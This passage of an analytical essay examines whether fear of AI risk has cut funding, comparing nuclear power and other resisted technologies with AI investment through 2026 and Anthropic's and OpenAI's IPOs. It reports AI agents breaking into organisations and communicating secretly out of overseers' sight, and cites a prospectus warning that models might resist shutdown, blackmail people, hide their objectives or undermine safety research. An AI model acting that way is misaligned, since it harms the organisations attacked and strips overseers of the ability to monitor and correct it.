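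Governments in other countries made different choices. Italy closed all four of its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and shut the last of them in 2023. France, which had turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, still got about 70 per cent of its electricity from its reactors.

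Investors may also come back. Technology firms are now among the main backers of new nuclear power in the United States because they need electricity for data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

In March 1971, the US Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing mostly at public expense. Opponents feared sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer, but they also argued that the aircraft would lose money. Boeing did not continue the project without public funding. Britain and France kept paying for their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, so the American doubts about profitability look justified.

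Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with tiny particles released high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a companion study, estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year by mid-century. These figures are very rough and don't account for unforeseen side effects.

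Until 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on the idea. The number passed 50 in 2009, after a prominent climate scientist had broken the taboo on discussing it. Money for experiments remained scarce because most climate scientists opposed them and government funders usually follow their advice. Campaigners also helped stop the two outdoor experiments that researchers had planned since 2010. Fear and doubt reinforced each other, because governments said they knew too little about the risks and then would not pay for experiments that might have told them more.

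That resistance has since weakened. In 2025 a British government research agency announced about £57 million for research that included small outdoor experiments, and a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million from private investors.

### The search for resisted technologies

The three cases that AI Impacts has studied in depth are nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had gained approval in the usual way.

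In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts looked for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. It concluded that social norms can be very effective when regulators enforce them. Officials get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful, so they have good reason to be cautious even when billions of dollars are at stake.

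According to the same summary, the three technologies would have had huge benefits, but it is unclear who could have collected them. Demand for vaccines was so high that a maker might have sold no more doses by finishing a month early. Cleaner air from nuclear power would have saved lives without earning electricity companies anything. If nobody could capture most of the value, there was little temptation to resist.

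AI Impacts' cases can't show how often fear stops a technology, because the researchers searched for technologies that didn't go ahead. To learn how often it happens, someone would have to start with a list of feared technologies and count how many went ahead anyway. According to the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers gathered possible examples by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked a promising one to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen other possibilities, from airships to nuclear explosives for construction, that nobody had yet investigated.

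Grace argues more broadly that restraint is a normal part of how people treat technology. Her examples include human cloning, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

Grace describes the list as guesses, partly inspired by another researcher's spreadsheet and by GPT-3, an early language model made by OpenAI. Some entries are weak. Fracking met strong opposition in several countries, but it made the United States the world's largest oil producer. Grace wonders whether nuclear and biological weapons belong on the list, since countries may have found them less useful than they seem.

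Her best evidence may be penicillin, which hardly anyone opposed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial infections. If a discovery that valuable could wait eleven years, the economic pressure to develop technologies may be weaker than people assume.

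### How AI compares

The table compares AI with these technologies on five features that may affect whether fear cuts off funding. The entries are rough judgements about each technology at the time when people were deciding whether to fund it.

| Technology | Main funders | Near-term profit | Military value | Ease of detection | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | mostly NIH | small but promising | possible | hard | contained experiments, artificial genes |
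| Gain-of-function research | mostly governments | almost none | possible | hard | safer experiments for some questions |
| Mirror bacteria | a few public grants | none | uncertain | hard | mirror molecules |
| Embryonic stem cells | NIH, states, companies | small | none | hard | adult cells |
| Nuclear power | electricity companies, governments | moderate and slow | through weapons | easy | other power stations, though coal kills more people |
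| Supersonic airliner | US government | doubtful | little | easy | ordinary jets |
| Solar geoengineering | a few governments and donors | little | little | easy at full scale | lower emissions |
| Frontier AI | customers, investors, lenders, suppliers | large | large | easy to find data centres, hard to see their use | more specialised AI |

The number of funders seems to matter a great deal. The White House could halt gain-of-function projects with one announcement because the government was paying for them. It could not stop stem cell research this way because California and private donors were willing to replace federal money. Frontier AI is closer to stem cell research because it has many possible investors, although only a few companies train frontier models and they depend on a few chip makers.

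AI Impacts expected the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful systems turned out to need large facilities and equipment that governments could track. They now do, as Anthropic's computing contracts show. But an inspector who finds a data centre may still be unable to tell whether it is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. Stopping only some projects may also reduce the risk less with AI than with nuclear power. A country that builds half as many reactors has roughly half the risk of an accident, while a single AI system might be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

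Safer substitutes made restraint easier in several cases. Genentech could still make insulin after it gave up on the natural gene. Grace suggests that more specialised AI systems, such as ones for medicine, could supply many of the benefits people want from AGI. Customers would probably accept specialised systems for some tasks, but a company that wants one system to do all of its office work would be harder to persuade.

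Military value makes restraint much harder, because fear can then bring in more money. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, and also warned the US government that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The secrecy had limited success at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. The warning helped start the American programme that built the bomb. The United States later gave up biological weapons, a decision that Bill Joy took as a model for AI, but the Soviet Union continued to develop them in secret.

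Grace replies that rivals do not always have a reason to race. In one of her games, two countries each have 10 units of wealth, and building AI costs 1 unit. If either builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything. Otherwise, a country that built it alone takes the other's wealth. Building alone is then worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −1,

so a country should hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, holding back costs it all 10 units whatever happens, and building too costs it only 6 on average. Each country therefore wants to do what the other does.

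Grace points out that the result depends on invented numbers. With these payoffs, both countries would race whenever the chance of disaster was below 45 per cent, and she cites a survey in which the typical AI researcher put the risk of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. But a country could lose far more than 10 units if everyone died. If it counted the loss as 100 units, mutual restraint would be stable whenever the chance of disaster was above about 8 per cent. So whether fear leads to a race or a halt depends partly on how bad the people in charge think extinction would be.

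Profit is the strongest reason to treat AI as a different case. A reader commenting on the online essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that politicians will find AI harder to regulate than nuclear power because a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. A reactor takes many years to build before it earns anything. AI Impacts put yearly AI funding at around $100 billion when it summarised its cases, and Meta alone expects to spend more than that on capital projects in 2026.

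According to the nuclear study, cheaper reactors could have saved the United States about $16 billion a year by replacing coal in generating a fifth of the country's electricity. Those savings would have been spread thinly across millions of households and businesses, few of which would have campaigned for them. Anthropic took in twice that amount in the first nine months of 2026, and its shareholders, lenders and suppliers would lose money if its work stopped.

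The American nuclear industry lost new investment despite its large sales, powerful companies and government support. But investment fell gradually, as safety rules raised costs, and existing reactors kept earning money for decades. None of the other technologies had an industry of comparable size when people tried to stop it.

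## Did AI researchers play down the risks to protect their funding?

Some AI researchers probably played down the risks to protect their funding, though most of the evidence comes from people who disagreed with them about those risks. In the 2010s many people in AI believed that talk of danger would cost the field money. Researchers who believed this had a reason to keep quiet about the risks, or to say that superintelligence was too distant to worry about.

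AI researchers had some reason to worry about their funding. Anyone who had worked through an AI winter knew that extravagant claims could lead to cuts when the results fell short, and the prediction that machines will take over the world is an extravagant claim as well as a warning. A researcher who dismissed it might have been afraid of alarming funders, or of disappointing them later. But many had also seen AI turn out to be much harder than they expected, and sincerely thought the prediction was wrong.

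### A hope that fear would drive investors away

Some people who wanted to slow AI down also expected fear of it to reduce funding. In 2012, after investors put $15 million into the AI start-up Vicarious, someone started a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. They imagined that the investment could lead to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, with little incentive to make them safe.

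One participant suggested making the danger so widely known that funding an AGI project without a safety plan would be a public relations disaster. The participant wrote that when many people fear something, they push for regulation and tend to scare off investors. One idea was to send out volunteers in business suits covered with happy-face stickers to ask strangers whether they had seen a robot that had been trying to make them happy.

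The people brainstorming this had no special knowledge of investors, but they hoped for the same outcome that AI's promoters feared.

### The exchange between Atkinson and Russell

One of those promoters was Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. On 30 June 2015 he spoke on an ITIF panel on whether superintelligent computers threatened humanity. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), he agreed that work on safety precautions should already be under way. But he warned that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or create a backlash that halted progress. He wanted AI research doubled or tripled, InsideSources reported, and he reproached other speakers for suggesting to politicians and journalists that "we could all die".

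None of the other speakers wanted to stop AI research. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, said there was not nearly enough work on making AI safe. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, he complained that billions of dollars a year went into making AI more capable, while very little time went into making it conform to human goals. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that AI with broad abilities was coming, but she too wanted more research funding, to build in protections.

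That December ITIF nominated AI "alarmists", including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, for its annual Luddite Award for hostility to technology. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quoted Atkinson's prediction that their campaign could dry up money for AI research, "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI". He suggested that no legislator would want to be known as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race. Gizmodo Australia quoted him as writing that fully autonomous AI, if it ever came, was "more like a century than a decade" away.

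If doubt threatens funding more than fear does, Atkinson took a risk by telling legislators that the goal was a century away. He could take that risk because he was promising cures for diseases and higher productivity, which might not require fully autonomous machines.

Russell replied to Atkinson on 24 December, together with Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) wrote that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide risks to humanity rather than risk losing money. This was a little unfair, since Atkinson had supported safety research and objected mainly to apocalyptic talk.

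Their better point was that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years when debate about its dangers intensified. They cited the $1 billion promised to the new OpenAI, partly by Musk, whom ITIF had labelled a Luddite. They also mentioned $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the British charity Leverhulme for research on keeping AI beneficial.

These figures show that two years of warnings had not stopped the funding, though investment might have grown even faster without the warnings. The largest sums came from private sources, while Atkinson's remark about legislators concerned public money. The gifts for safety research are consistent with his prediction that money for controlling AI would survive, but his main claim was only a guess about how politicians would react.

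ITIF gave the alarmists its award in January 2016, after they came first in a public vote with 27 per cent. ITIF (2016) again warned that panic could discourage investment, this time both public and private.

### Silence and accidents

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes colleagues who, to protect funding, preferred not to mention the risks. He knows the field very well, but this is one man's account of people he disagrees with.

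Russell sometimes gives other explanations for the researchers' attitude. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, adapted from the book, discusses a report in which prominent AI researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspects that the main reason for the researchers' claim was "tribalism", meaning that they felt their field was under attack and united to defend it.

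Russell has also described how physicists in the early 1930s dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms. He thinks they did so because they did not want it to be true. If AI researchers were doing the same, their denial may have had little to do with money.

The dispute was partly about how to talk about AI in public. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a largely admiring post about Russell's *Human Compatible*, ends its discussion of this debate with a joke that Russell quotes. In the joke, sceptics and believers both think that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic, but the sceptics stress not panicking and the believers stress starting work. If the two camps wanted nearly the same research, they differed mainly in how publicly they were willing to discuss the danger, and a worry about funding could easily influence that.

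Russell argues, against those who prefer silence, that accidents do more damage than warnings. He blames Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for severely limiting the growth of nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, he writes, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had immediately before Chernobyl. He asks rhetorically whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He also argues that AI will bring no benefits if nobody deals with the risks.

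Suppose that open discussion of the dangers would certainly cost AI 5 per cent of its funding, and that a serious accident would cost it 50 per cent. The discussion would be worthwhile financially if it reduced the chance of an accident by more than ten percentage points. A single researcher may still prefer to say nothing, because speaking out could cost them a grant, while everyone in the field would share the benefit of avoiding an accident.

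The history of nuclear power only partly supports Russell, because stricter safety rules were already making American reactors more expensive before Three Mile Island. Concern about danger can therefore cost an industry money by leading to regulation, even before a major accident.

### Scepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, published a paper in 2018 on whether people might use doubts about superintelligence for political purposes. He distinguished doubts people raise to understand the subject from doubts they raise for other purposes. His main example of the second kind was the tobacco industry, which began in the 1950s to promote the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Baum thought AI companies might use the same method to avoid regulation, and that academics might play down superintelligence to protect their field's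 reputation and funding.

Baum's paper documents the history of tobacco and fossil fuels well, but it has much less evidence about AI. He found only "hints" that anyone was already using doubt this way. One was a 2018 essay that told readers to marvel at AI specialists instead of fearing AI. He also noted that Eric Schmidt of Google and Mark Zuckerberg had expressed scepticism, but allowed that the idea that Zuckerberg was protecting his business might be conjecture.

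Some of Baum's evidence counts against the suspicion that researchers played down the risks to protect their funding. The sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most did not appear to have ties to industry. In a survey of 45 projects trying to build AGI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum also thought researchers had little need to defend their funding in 2018, because AI was obviously useful. His paper is best read as a forecast of what might happen if regulation threatened large profits or another AI winter arrived.

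Stronger evidence would show people saying one thing in private and another in public. Baum cites such a case at ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed that the climate was changing while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. Russell described something similar in AI when he told NDTV that several chief executives had privately expressed fears that only Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had stated in public. One of these executives thought a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Russell did not name them, so nobody else can check the story.

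In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and other concerns but left this one out, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Altman was hardly hiding his view, because he and Amodei signed a public statement the same year that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

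Neither Altman nor Amodei joined Russell and about 800 others who called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) reported that Russell blamed their investors, who he said would not tolerate anyone with "second thoughts". If he is right, an executive can call AI dangerous without losing investors as long as the company keeps building it. But they may have had other reasons for not signing, such as believing that a ban would not work.

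### Warnings as advertising

Some critics of the AI companies think warnings bring in money. They argue that executives who say their product might end civilisation are also telling investors how powerful it is. The earlier investment model showed that this is possible in principle, because frightening news can also make a project seem more likely to succeed.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a broader version of the charge. It argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work" and points out that American, British and European policies have given a lot of attention to hypothetical future systems. The writer Ted Chiang had earlier based a critique on the idea that worries about AI risk came from Silicon Valley. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress that people in policy debates often took talk of AGI for either a pipe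 dream or a marketing ploy, but that the companies' scientists and engineers were entirely serious about it.

The critics can show that companies gave warnings while raising money, and that governments listened. It is much harder to show that the warnings persuaded anyone to invest, since investors also saw better products and rapidly growing sales. Some of the policies that Noema mentions require developers to share technical information with the government and demonstrate that their models are safe. A company would not normally use warnings to get such rules unless it expected them to hurt its competitors more.

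*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) argues that Chiang was also wrong about where the worries came from. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory, and Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Soares and Yudkowsky say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

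So the companies did not invent these warnings to sell AI, but they may repeat them partly because it helps their business. An executive can sincerely fear AI and also notice that saying so impresses investors. Altman published his 2015 warning months before OpenAI existed, which suggests he believed it, but the same opinion may have become useful once he had a company to fund. Soares and Yudkowsky add that none of this affects whether the danger is real. If executives profit from talking about the danger, that is a reason to trust them less, but it is very weak evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do.

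Atkinson and these critics could both be right, because they had different funders in mind. A politician who supports AI research gets little of the profit and may be blamed if something goes wrong, whereas an investor gets a share of the profit and, as the earlier calculations showed, bears very little of the harm to others. The same warning could therefore make it harder for a professor to win a government grant and easier for a company to sell shares.

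No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether warnings about AI change support for research funding. A simple experiment would randomly assign people to read a warning about extinction from AI, a description of AI's growing abilities that doesn't mention danger, or nothing about AI. Researchers could then ask everyone how much public money should go to capabilities research and how much to safety research. They would have to ask about the two separately because Atkinson expected money for controlling AI to survive.

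The closest available evidence is an October 2025 poll from the Future of Life Institute, in which three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. The institute campaigns on this subject, so it is not a neutral source. People can also want strict rules for a technology and still want their government to fund research on it, as most do with medicines.

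## What did investors do when AI's dangers were openly stated?

Since 2023, investors have heard many public warnings about AI, some from the executives asking for their money. Frontier developers still raised larger and larger sums. Their clearest setbacks came when investors doubted that the spending would pay off.

### Warnings and investment from 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no frontier developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered an AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. xAI raised $6 billion the following year.

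Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others published their one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction on 30 May 2023. On the same day, the chip maker Nvidia was valued at more than $1 trillion for the first time. Its shares had jumped the week before, when it forecast quarterly sales about 50 per cent higher than analysts expected.

Stanford's AI Index put private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. Total private investment in AI fell by about 7 per cent in 2023, but it had also fallen in 2022, before either warning.

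Unlike earlier warnings, those of 2026 followed actual incidents. During the summer, companies revealed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into real organisations. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and WGCU reported that agents from Anthropic and other developers had also hacked companies. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that some agents had communicated secretly on message boards and disused wiki pages. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Four days later Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

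Anthropic's customers kept paying, and the company took in about $17 billion from July to September, more than in the first half of the year. AI Central reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index made up largely of technology shares, closed at a record high on 6 October.

The table sets each warning beside a large investment, or an attempt to raise one, in the following months.

| Date | Warning | Investment soon afterwards |
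|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Letter asking for a six-month pause | Inflection AI, a start-up, raised $1.3 billion in June |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction | Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement against superintelligence | Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in November |
| July to September 2026 | Disclosures of break-ins by AI agents | OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March |
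| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's call to slow the frontier | Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in November |

Large deals take months to negotiate, so some of these investors had probably begun talks before the warnings. They still had time to withdraw. The warnings didn't stop these investors, but may have led others to put in less.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share sale is the most direct example, because the company warned of the dangers and asked for money in the same document. Reuters described a leaked draft of the prospectus on 28 September. Three days later, *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that investors were eager to buy and that the sale might value the company at more than $2 trillion, even though the draft had several pages on existential risks.

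The public version of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages (28 per cent) to risks. SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250 pages (at most about 15 per cent), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

The most quoted passage in Anthropic's SEC filing is more careful than many headlines implied. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) printed the whole sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The passage gives no probability, but Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

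Anthropic also warned, much more specifically, that its models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its models now write a large share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warned that it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It also said its most capable models could already give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

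The law partly explains this candour. American companies must tell investors about serious risks before selling them shares, and can be sued for leaving one out. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Investors may therefore treat such lists as routine. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania, whom CBS News also consulted, thought these were not ordinary technology risks. He said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that its capabilities could outpace safety.

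A prospectus covers risks to an investment, so Anthropic described harm to the public mainly through its effect on the company. For example, it wrote that a serious accident with any developer's AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, which could hurt its business. It wrote much more in the 93 pages about how a catastrophe might reduce its profits than about how one would harm everyone else.

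Amodei and his colleagues at Anthropic had talked about AI's dangers for years, so investors who were going to avoid the company for that reason had probably done so already.

### The largest IPO in history

On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and it sold far more of them than it had first planned. If the warnings had frightened many buyers, it would probably have had to sell fewer shares or accept a lower price.

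The initial sale included about 980 million shares, counting those sold by existing shareholders. The banks running it bought another 147 million through an over-allotment option, a right to buy extra shares at the same price if demand was strong. That brought the public sale to $93.5 billion. AI Central had reported a target of about $75 billion. The price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion.

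The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. At that price, the shares in the public sale were worth about $16 billion more than their buyers had paid. Anthropic could apparently have charged more and still sold them all.

None of the investors and analysts whom WGCU quoted on Anthropic's IPO mentioned the danger of AI as a reason to buy or to stay away. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had invested in Anthropic early, said he had been waiting for the IPO. Altimeter asked for $5 billion of shares, the largest request in its 20-year history. Gerstner considered Anthropic one of the best ways to invest in AI applications, and had reduced his holdings in companies that make chips and build data centres. Andrew Rocco, an analyst at Zacks, said he had never seen a company grow so fast and be so dominant. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar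 was less sure how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

Amodei said at the ceremony opening trading that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. Investors who bought that day and took him at his word knew they were giving money to someone who had promised to put safety before their profits.

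The share price then moved a great deal in two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00, the offer price |
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close |
| 24 November | about $78 |
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close |
| 30 November | about $106 |
| 2 December | $111.78 at the close |
| 3 December | about $123 at its highest |

finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026) attributes the early fall to worries about the cost of building AI, and to reports of an alleged spy plot against Nvidia. Both hurt AI shares generally. At the high point on 3 December, the people who had bought at $83 were 48 per cent ahead.

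Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on Monday 30 November, although the company had just given shareholders a reason to sell. Amodei had said that it would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, to improve safety and security. But MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* also lists an analyst's estimate of faster revenue growth and a decision by the index company MSCI to add Anthropic to its global indexes. Funds that track those indexes have to buy the shares, so some of the expected buyers would not consider the danger at all. The delay evidently did not outweigh the good news, though it may have kept the shares from rising further.

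### When investors doubted the returns

Investors have reacted much more visibly to doubts about cost and profit. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best available model on many mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and buying the chips, but it was still surprisingly low. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

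DeepSeek had made advanced AI look easier to build, and investors feared that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. The investors had not concluded that advanced AI was impossible. The companies buying those chips did not cut back either. Within two weeks, Google's parent company announced capital expenditure of about $75 billion for 2025, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the middle of the year.

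A lower share price affects funding mainly when a company wants to sell new shares, or when the drop frightens its executives into spending less. The DeepSeek shock was too short to have much effect in either way.

The market fall of October 2026 lasted longer. Investors worried that technology companies were spending enormous sums without showing when they would earn the money back. On 22 October an index of chip makers fell 6.7 per cent. Meta fell 7 per cent, a day after announcing that it wanted to sell non-voting shares to help pay for AI. On 30 October the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, fell 3.5 per cent. It ended the month 6.65 per cent lower, its worst month since March 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*.

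In this mood, almost any spending plan could lower some company's share price. Meta raised the low end of its capital expenditure forecast, and investors sold its shares. Other technology companies gave spending figures below what analysts had expected, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), a report by HedgeCo.Net. Lower spending might please those companies' shareholders, but it means fewer orders for chip makers.

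OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time. The *Financial Times* reported that some investors reduced their commitments and that OpenAI cut its target by a third and its valuation by 11 per cent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps*, a syndicated account of the story, attributes the cuts to the fall in AI shares, unease about the cost of AI and competition from Anthropic's IPO. By early November OpenAI had reportedly secured about $11 billion, though the round was still open. One backer said OpenAI had started raising money when investors were enthusiastic and the market had then turned.

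Few other events since the 2023 pause letter have so clearly left a frontier developer with less money than it wanted. The investors had known about the break-in at Hugging Face for months, and OpenAI still asked for a much higher valuation in September. They became reluctant only after the market fell, and even the reduced valuation was 47 per cent higher than the one in March.

Anthropic's expected valuation fell in a similar way, from above $2 trillion at the start of October to about $1.5 trillion by the time of the sale. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure came from the press before bankers had set a price. But the main warnings in the draft prospectus had already leaked by the start of October, whereas the market fell between then and the sale. Anthropic still sold more shares than planned, so doubts about the returns seem to have made its funding more expensive without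 reducing the amount.

### OpenAI's postponed IPO

OpenAI's postponed IPO is the best candidate for a case where danger delayed funding. On 11 September 2026 Altman told *Fortune* that the company would not go public that year because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment". He said OpenAI had work to do on safety and needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. He also said that taking a roughly 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

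OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 IPO before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. When it announced on 8 June that it had filed a draft prospectus, it said the IPO might "be a while" because some things were easier to do as a private company. Later that month the *New York Times* reported that it would probably wait. Its bankers had warned that unsteady technology shares could reduce demand from individual investors, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). SpaceX's recent IPO particularly worried them. Its shares had dropped from $202 to $153 in about a week, Gain reported in *OpenAI may push IPO to next year*.

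In August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027, possibly earlier if business went well. OpenAI's recent results were worse than shareholders had hoped and did not help the case for an earlier listing. Revenue had grown from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

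So OpenAI already expected to delay its IPO when Altman spoke to *Fortune*. Concern about safety may have ended the small chance of an IPO in 2026, and it gave him a more dignified reason for the delay than a weak market. Both reasons could be sincere. The case that safety caused the delay would be much stronger if OpenAI had waited despite excellent market conditions.

Investors had not refused to fund OpenAI, either. They wanted the IPO so much that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by up to 12 per cent on 26 June after the report that it might be late. OpenAI had raised $122 billion privately in March, and within weeks of Altman's interview it was looking for another $30 billion. The delay kept it from asking stock-market investors for money while it continued to ask others.

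Anthropic faced the same dangers that September but kept its plans for an IPO while its own chief executive was calling for a slowdown, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* (2026). It differed from OpenAI mainly in having stronger sales growth and smaller losses.

### Why these events are not a controlled test

Researchers can't run a controlled experiment to measure how fear affects investment in frontier AI. They would need to take many similar companies, warn the investors in half of them and compare the results, but there are only a few frontier developers, and every investor hears the same news.

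The warnings also came at times of rapid progress, which made people want to invest. The break-in at Hugging Face frightened many people partly because it showed how much AI agents could do. If fear reduced investment by 10 per cent while better models and growing sales doubled it, investment would still rise by 80 per cent, and an observer might conclude that fear had no effect.

Some investors may have stayed away unnoticed, since people who refuse to invest rarely announce it, while those who invest $5 billion get interviewed. If buyers wanted three times as many shares as Anthropic had for sale, those behind half of that demand could withdraw for fear of human extinction and the company would still sell every share. It might get a lower price, but nobody outside would know why.

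Fear of AI can also overlap with doubt about its returns. An investor who says that AI may not earn enough could be thinking of the cost of chips, or of laws that frightened voters might demand. For example, technology shares fell after the American elections of November 2026 because investors expected Congress to be stricter with the industry.

There are also only two or three events of each kind to compare. In DeepSeek's case, the doubt lasted weeks and spending continued. In OpenAI's case, investors cut what they offered. So few events can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

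### Why share prices may omit extinction

A share price reflects a risk when people who believe in the risk can make money by acting on it. An investor who expects a ban on AI can sell Anthropic shares now and buy them back for less after the ban. If enough investors sell, the price falls before any law passes.

No investment would be of any use after human extinction. An investor who fears extinction therefore has no financial reason to prefer cash to shares, and may hold the same shares as someone who isn't worried.

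A high price for Anthropic's shares is therefore very weak evidence of how likely its investors think extinction is. It is better evidence of their views on lesser disasters that they would survive, such as a huge lawsuit or a ban.

The risk of extinction could still affect the choice between spending and saving, because money saved for retirement is useless to someone who will not live to retire. Some economists have looked for signs of this in interest rates.

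### Real interest rates

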